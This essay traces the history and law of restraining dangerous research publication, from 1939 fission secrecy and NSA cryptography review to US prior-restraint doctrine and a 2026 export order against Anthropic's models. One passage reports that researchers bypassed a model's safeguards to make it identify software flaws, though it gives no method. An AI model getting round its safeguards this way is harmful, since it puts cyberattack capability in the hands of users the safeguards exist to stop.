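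### Szilard's failed pact

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. From 1933 he looked for an element that gives off more neutrons than it takes in, so that each atom could set off others in a chain reaction. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he had then. They also suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

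In January 1939 Szilard heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If this process, called fission, also released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. When Szilard pleaded for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard wanted to assume the danger was real and prepare for it.

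On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he asked that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium released neutrons. But he presented this as a possibility, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

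The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold them. When the French paper came out, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought that Columbia's silence would force Joliot to join, because Columbia could read Joliot's results while withholding its own. That might have worked if Joliot's group had mainly wanted information, but it also wanted to be first, partly because it needed money to develop nuclear power.

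On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts.

The plan had wide support. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed it, and its organisers expected *Nature* to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, knew of the plan. Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait, although he doubted that anyone could build the bomb or keep the secret.

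Joliot refused. Around 5 April his group cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding. The Washington group had seen neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained that the paper was harmless, and Joliot still answered that he would publish. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review* that someone had sent in before all the Americans joined.)

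The news report can't have been the main reason, since correcting it made no difference. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group didn't believe everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

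When the French did their first experiment to detect these neutrons, only Columbia was doing anything similar, but Fermi and the French both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to detect them. Neither Fermi nor Joliot knew that an agreement between the two of them would have covered almost everyone who mattered, at least for a few months.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists alerted theirs in two letters. These warnings led to official research on nuclear energy in both countries.

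### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up papers they needed to establish themselves. The committee left the matter to the physicists. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

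A few physicists had already started withholding their work. In February, Szilard (1940) sent Tate a manuscript and told him that somebody should ask Washington about it, because the government was interested in the subject. He also asked *Physical Review* to hold his detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper.

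Asking authors one at a time could fail when they didn't recognize that their results were dangerous. On 15 June *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the process Turner had described, but McMillan and Abelson hadn't connected their work with fission. Someone who had seen Turner's unpublished paper would have spotted the danger immediately, which is a good argument for having one group read every paper.

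Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed such a group in April, at a meeting of the National Research Council, according to Smyth. He became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium and began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. The arrangement was simple:

1. Editors sent papers on fission to Breit's committee before publishing them.
2. Members passed the papers around by post and commented on them.
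3. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones only among a limited number of researchers.
4. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any legal authority or the involvement of officials. The physicists eventually got credit for their withheld work. *Physical Review* published many of the papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

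The war explains much of this success. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit also approached editors as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, whereas Szilard was an unemployed refugee when he approached the French.

Breit also had an easier task. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so a handful of editors could stop almost all of them. The 1939 plan had also needed the Paris group's cooperation. By the summer of 1940 the British were already withholding their results, and the fall of France had broken up the Paris group. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, while Joliot stayed in occupied France.

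Protecting authors' credit mattered, but Weisskopf's cable had offered much the same protection in 1939. American authors, however, could rely on their own editors and a national scientific body to honour the promise, while Joliot would have had to rely on rivals abroad.

### Graphite and the German reactor

The best-known claim for the embargo concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia who had decided against secrecy the year before, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

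German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

He was right to hedge, because secrecy didn't cause the German mistake and only removed one way of discovering it. If Fermi's number had been published, the Germans would still have had to trust it over their own and work out what had gone wrong. Even then they would have had only a reactor design. To get a bomb, they would have needed to build the reactor, make plutonium in it, extract the plutonium and design a weapon, all during a war. Secrecy may well have helped to keep them from a working reactor, but saying that it kept them from a bomb goes too far.

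The embargo also kept Anderson and Fermi's result from physicists on the Allied side, and restricted circulation only works if it includes the people who need the results. The French physicists who escaped to England had chosen deuterium too, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the result could have changed their approach as well.

### How Soviet physicists read the silence

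In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Nobody in America responded in print. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet bomb project's leader, later said that this "complete lack of any American response" had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, found the remark in a book by the American physicist Herbert York. This third-hand recollection is weak evidence of how much the inference mattered at the time.

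The reasoning was sound, however, because American physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission and then stopped. That change was better evidence than the absence of cryptography from the proofs AI companies published in 2026.

Americans didn't hide the censorship very well either. TIME reported during the war that scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by letting more harmless fission papers through, but anyone who looked for the interesting ones would still have noticed their absence. The embargo showed that there was something to hide without revealing the carbon measurement or Turner's route to plutonium.

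### Threats to cryptographers

By the 1970s, university researchers were inventing encryption methods in a field the NSA had until then largely kept to itself. The agency reads foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. It feared that open research would lead other countries to adopt codes it couldn't break, or expose weaknesses in American ones. It couldn't simply replace its equipment, because some of the machines in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

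In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that presenting cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium without a licence might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. The agency had been considering export law, though, as one of several ways to keep cryptography from becoming public.

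The letter worried the MIT researchers who had described RSA in one of the papers, and they stopped distributing the paper while lawyers studied the question. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his defence as it would for a professor's, according to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. His supervisor gave the talk for him. The symposium went ahead, and the government prosecuted nobody.

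In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act to forbid him to describe its principles to anyone except federal agents. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed. The office gave no reason or end date, and didn't tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

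### Inman asks for a dialogue

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA almost exactly when Meyer sent his letter. Senior staff told him the agency could do nothing, ask for a new law, or seek voluntary cooperation. The argument for doing nothing was that a public dispute would prompt foreign governments to buy better encryption. Inman tried the law first. His lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but it made no progress because both Congress and the White House were leaning towards fewer controls.

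The admiral had more luck at Berkeley, though his first hour with a room of hostile academics was unproductive. The vice chancellor then asked the academics what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth about the danger, and the two sides started discussing compromises.

In 1979 Inman made the first public speech by an NSA director. According to ACM (1994), the computer scientists' professional society, he called for a dialogue with researchers and warned that the agency would seek legal powers if they couldn't find a satisfactory solution. Researchers therefore knew, as they negotiated a voluntary scheme, that the NSA might try to make restrictions compulsory if the talks failed.

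### Voluntary review by the NSA

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They had neither asked for nor received security clearances, so they couldn't examine the agency's evidence, and this made them reluctant to give the NSA more power than it could justify.

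In 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could decline to take part, and those who took part could ignore the advice.

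Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, so a reviewer might restrict both. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. What had happened to his patent gave him reason to fear this. But Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography and a prominent critic of the agency, voted for the scheme. He had come to accept that national security was a legitimate concern.

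The NSA also complained that a dangerous manuscript would reach the journal's referees as soon as it reached the agency, and worried that it might never receive a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough. Breit's committee had less reason to fear either problem, because editors sent it the papers before publishing them.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how it resolved both cases. Pierce judged the scheme a failure and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 would be a respectable share. But MIT had already been sending the NSA all its cryptography research, so some of the 46 may have been sent out of that earlier habit rather than because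 of the scheme.

Later accounts support Wallerstein's view. In 1994, ACM found that the two-year trial was still running. Some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request and others had made minor changes, but the requests were few, and ACM found no lasting chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reached the same conclusion, relying on ACM's report. The NSA also apparently helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and his colleagues, and Shamir thanked the agency.

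### Why the review mattered less and less

The scheme never collapsed as Szilard's pact had, but it seems to have faded because it covered a shrinking share of cryptography research. The NSA had foreseen this in 1982, when it warned that private companies were drawing more researchers into the field. American academics might send their papers to the agency out of courtesy, but a cryptographer in another country had no reason to do so.

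For private researchers, pressure on the employer could be more effective than an invitation to submit. In a July 1989 post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) claimed that Xerox had refused to let Ralph Merkle send a paper on encryption to a journal. He had heard that the NSA, a large customer, had threatened to take its business elsewhere, but the post does not prove this. Gilmore sold nothing to the NSA and had a copy of the paper, so he made it public. If the story was true, the threat worked on Xerox but failed to keep the paper secret because an outsider had a copy.

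The case for secrecy also weakened because banks and other businesses needed good encryption to protect money and records, and foreign agents could have done serious damage by tampering with that data. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), even Inman came to think he should have worried less about this research. With hindsight, he would have been more interested in how soon people could use the new systems.

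### What made the difference

| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did researchers share a view of the threat? | No. Fermi, Bohr and the French thought a bomb unlikely | Largely, once Germany was overrunning France | No. The NSA feared for its intelligence; many researchers saw a need for better encryption |
| Did they trust the reviewer? | There was no reviewer, only a promise between rivals | Yes. Fellow physicists read the papers | Not at first; more so once they saw how little it asked for |
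| Who was covered? | Every laboratory outside the dictatorships had to agree | American journals, with Britain already silent | American authors who chose to take part |
| How did authors keep credit? | Journals would hold dated manuscripts | The same, with publication after the war | They published almost everything as usual |
| Could others find the result? | Yes. Two groups did so within weeks | Theory easily; measurements less so | Yes, with little equipment |

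Agreement about the threat seems to have mattered most, because the other arrangements were partly in place in 1939 and still failed. Physicists in 1940 could see who would use a bomb against whom, and a paper on plutonium could not help ordinary people defend themselves. A paper on encryption, however, might help a bank protect its customers as well as help a foreign government hide its messages.

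Trust was easier to build. Even the NSA, which cryptographers deeply distrusted at first, gained their trust by asking for very little. The cryptographers' review group of 2026 starts in a position closer to that of Breit's committee because its members are the researchers' own colleagues, but it has no arrangement for journals to send it papers.

Some withheld results were easier to rediscover than others. Between mid-1939 and early 1940, researchers in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator, so Szilard's withheld calculations were less of a secret than he hoped. The carbon figure was better protected because it required a difficult experiment, which the Germans got wrong. Most cryptographic results are more like Szilard's calculations, since a rival needs only talent and time to reach them.

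The record of voluntary press censorship suggests that war only partly explains compliance. Pierce describes an American scheme in the First World War that largely failed because publications that hadn't joined printed the censored information. In the Second World War, the government issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information that might help the enemy, and compliance was generally good. In 1954 the Commerce Department asked businesses not to send unclassified "strategic" data abroad, but the request was so vague that almost anything might qualify, and most businesses largely ignored it.

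## When can the law forbid publication, and how is that enforced?

Businesses could ignore the Commerce Department's 1954 request because it was voluntary. To forbid a publication, the US government usually needs a court order, which courts very rarely grant. Lawyers call an order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint. Judges distrust prior restraint more than punishment after publication because it can keep the public from ever seeing the material the government considered dangerous.

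### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and one judge had closed a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four, but said the government could still forbid publication in a few exceptional cases, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

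Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. Lower courts barred the *Times* from publishing them for about two weeks. On 30 June 1971 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban. The six justices gave different reasons. In the best-known opinion, Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

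Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to apply that test of direct and immediate damage to any scheme for classifying AI research. Most AI papers would be hard to suppress under it. If a paper describes a better way to train models, someone else still has to spend months and a great deal of money before any harm follows, so the damage is neither direct nor immediate. Working code that attacks unpatched hospital systems comes much closer to meeting the test.

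Judges are more tolerant of licensing schemes, in which people need approval before they release something and can challenge a refusal. Mark and Scher call such a scheme an administrative prior restraint, and think the courts would probably accept one for AI models as long as developers got fair procedures.

### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, goes further than any other American secrecy law. It restricts all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, without an official having to classify it. The restriction covers even a bomb design that a physicist works out at home without government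 money or documents.

Someone who discloses restricted data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had reason to believe it would have that effect. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

Prosecutors seldom use these powers. In 2008 they accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. Some of the documents contained restricted data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over a leak can force the government to confirm or reveal more secrets, so officials often prefer to punish leakers administratively.

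### The hydrogen bomb article

The government used the Act against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews, without ever having access to classified documents. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

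The magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft to check. Officials said it contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The government argued that even if Morland had found each fact in public sources, putting them together could give another country something new. The magazine replied that anyone could put them together, and pointed to an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Its editors had refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy, so they couldn't read some of the evidence in their own case.

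Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He doubted that anybody could use Morland's description to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were mostly history and which no statute had authorised the government to stop, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly provided for injunctions. He reasoned that blocking the article by mistake would damage the magazine's freedom of speech, but allowing it by mistake might help to cause a nuclear war.

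That comparison makes it very hard for a publisher to win. A judge who counts only the size of the worst outcome will forbid almost anything connected with a catastrophe, however little the article adds to the chance of one. Warren did consider what Morland's article might add, but he found only that it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country, which is much weaker than Stewart's "surely".

The injunction lasted almost six months, but the secret came out through other sources. In May a researcher working for the magazine's side found a report with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, then described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection* in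 Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

Suing made matters worse for the government. Few readers would have known whether to believe a freelance writer's theory of the hydrogen bomb, but they could infer from the lawsuit that he was at least partly right. The lawsuit also drew in people like Hansen. Gidney later saw the same effect when Google announced its secret quantum circuits. The appeal court heard arguments but never ruled, so no higher court has decided whether the government can restrict nuclear information that a private citizen works out alone.

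### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office silenced George Davida, applies much more narrowly, to inventions in patent applications. The office screens every application and shows the defence agencies any that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it for as long as it thinks necessary.

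An inventor who breaks the order risks the prison term and fine that Davida faced, and can also lose the right to a patent. Applicants also need a licence to file abroad within six months of filing at home, which stops them from avoiding the order by applying in another country.

The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation from the agency that wanted the secrecy. If the two can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Proving the loss is difficult because an inventor who was never allowed to sell a device has no sales to offer as evidence.

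Because a secrecy order forbids inventors to discuss their inventions, few can expect the kind of outcry that preceded the withdrawal of Davida's order.

An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Developers already keep many training methods as trade secrets, and a mathematical attack on a cipher is hard to patent. The Act also cannot stop someone from publishing before they file.

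### Export rules stop at publication

Export controls cover far more technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Under the rules on deemed exports, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

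These rules exempt information published without restriction and the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share widely. A laboratory loses the exemption for fundamental research if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the exemption for published material with a similar one in sanctions law and says that both protect free access to information.

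US export rules exempt published research, so cutting the methods from the H5N1 papers could have brought those methods under the rules. Dutch officials, by contrast, required a licence for publication itself.

Encryption was an exception to the American rules in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. An appeal court agreed in 1999, then set its opinion aside to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the court could do so, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

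Other judges have taken a middle position, treating code as partly expressive and partly functional. Mark and Scher cite appeals court decisions from 2000 and 2001 that take this view and let the government regulate what code does more freely than what it communicates. In February 2026, another appeals court held, in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

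Bernstein's argument applies poorly to model weights. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, but nobody reads a model's billions of parameters to learn what its developer thinks. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights, which they compare to the version of a program that only a machine uses. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, still argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns.

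In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS created the first export category for weights, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the rule exempted most weights, including any that a developer had published. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to an office in many foreign countries, but could have published them online without one. This was consistent with export law, which exempts published information, but it left the only irreversible kind of release uncontrolled. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

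### What Commerce ordered Anthropic to do

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

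On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

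Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
2. A section of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might otherwise get hold of a particular item.

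The letter was of the "is informed" type, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a company without public notice. BIS had already used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one that covered foreign nationals everywhere.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known,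 and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic's account is the easier one to check, because it later named the models it had tested, including its own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, which could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order kept a good tool from defenders, while attackers could get the same capabilities elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But Anthropic had a product to sell, and the government published no technical evidence that outsiders could compare with its claims.

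### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic's customers used the model on servers that the company controlled and never received the weights. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

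The Commerce Department could argue that a user might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and the deemed export rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

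Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought weights were the clearest case of controlled technology. He thought some of a model's answers might also qualify, if they gave a user the information needed to develop or use a controlled item such as cyberattack software. Either theory would justify a much narrower order. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some who could fix the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers wouldn't require cutting off a Canadian lawyer drafting contracts.

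The second ground also fits the order badly, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that the government assesses the models' risks itself.

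Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier in the year. EFF believes the order may have been another punishment, since other models with similar abilities faced no such controls. This doesn't prove a motive, but a public rule with stated criteria would have made EFF's suspicion much easier to test.

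### How the order ended

Commerce let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day. The government got two things from Anthropic at the same time, perhaps in return. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more requests that are harmless. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

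Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once it could use Fable again, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. As with *The Progressive*, the government backed down before an appeal court could rule on whether it had been entitled to act.

An executive order of 2 June had asked, but not required, developers to show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't do so. Admiral Inman's invitation to cryptographers in 1979 had carried a similar warning.

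OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House finished its framework for voluntary evaluations by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Developers can ask the government what the rules are, but the public can't judge whether officials apply them evenly.

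### A car maker's injunction

Companies can also ask courts for publication bans. In 2013 Volkswagen went to the English High Court to stop three researchers at Birmingham and Nijmegen universities from publishing an attack on Megamos Crypto, the encryption used by a chip in the electronic keys of many cars. A thief who could break it could start a car without its key. The researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer months before the planned publication, much as coordinated disclosure recommends.

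Volkswagen's case rested on confidentiality. The researchers had worked out the secret algorithm from a program sold on the internet, and the judge thought that whoever wrote the program had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. An applicant for a temporary ban on publication in English law has to show that it would probably win at trial, which is a stricter test than for other temporary orders. The judge decided that Volkswagen had met this test and granted the injunction. The researchers had declined to publish their paper without the algorithm, and would have been in contempt of court if they had then published it in full.

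The paper appeared in 2015, after a two-year delay, with one sentence removed. That was a long delay for such a small cut, and it left car owners without a full account of the weakness in their keys. The delay may still have kept some thieves from learning the method, which matters because the chip in an old car key can't be updated over the internet.

An AI developer could use the same kind of claim against a former employee who published its training methods, or against a website offering stolen weights. The claim would be much harder to use against an outsider who reached the same result independently, because the paper would not contain the developer's secrets.

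### Federally funded research

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, sets US government policy on university research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Otherwise, officials may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows it.

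Under the directive, officials must decide early whether to classify research, and openly accept the burdens of secrecy if they do. Classified work needs cleared staff and secure rooms, and a university can refuse to host it. Officials cannot informally require a paper to leave out details. This is partly why the government, which had paid for the H5N1 research without classifying it, could only ask for cuts to the papers.

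Private AI companies get no such protection from NSDD-189, which covers federally funded work and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research. They have little need for it, because the ordinary classification system applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official therefore can't classify a paper that Anthropic wrote with its own money.

### Which laws could reach an AI paper?

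| Legal tool | Could it stop an AI research paper? | Could it stop the release of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if the paper contains nuclear information that the Act restricts | Probably not, unless the model was built to hold such information |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if someone applies for a patent on the method | Very unlikely |
| Export controls | Unlikely, because published research is exempt | Possibly for closed weights sent abroad; doubtful for weights that anyone can download |
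| Classification | Only if the government owns, produces or controls the information | The same |
| A company's claim for breach of confidence | Yes, if the paper contains the company's secrets | Yes, if the weights are stolen |

The law may be able to restrict a model's answers more easily than a paper about the model. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate technical information that the export rules and the stricter arms rules control. But Congress and the agencies designed those rules for someone sending a known document to a known recipient. A company can't easily apply for a licence covering an answer its model hasn't written yet and a user it can't identify.

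Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could classify AI research, and they suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. That model would need substantial changes. A country that learns how to build a bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which other governments can watch for, whereas someone who learns a better training method needs chips that many businesses buy for ordinary reasons. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons does, and that secrecy would be harder to enforce.

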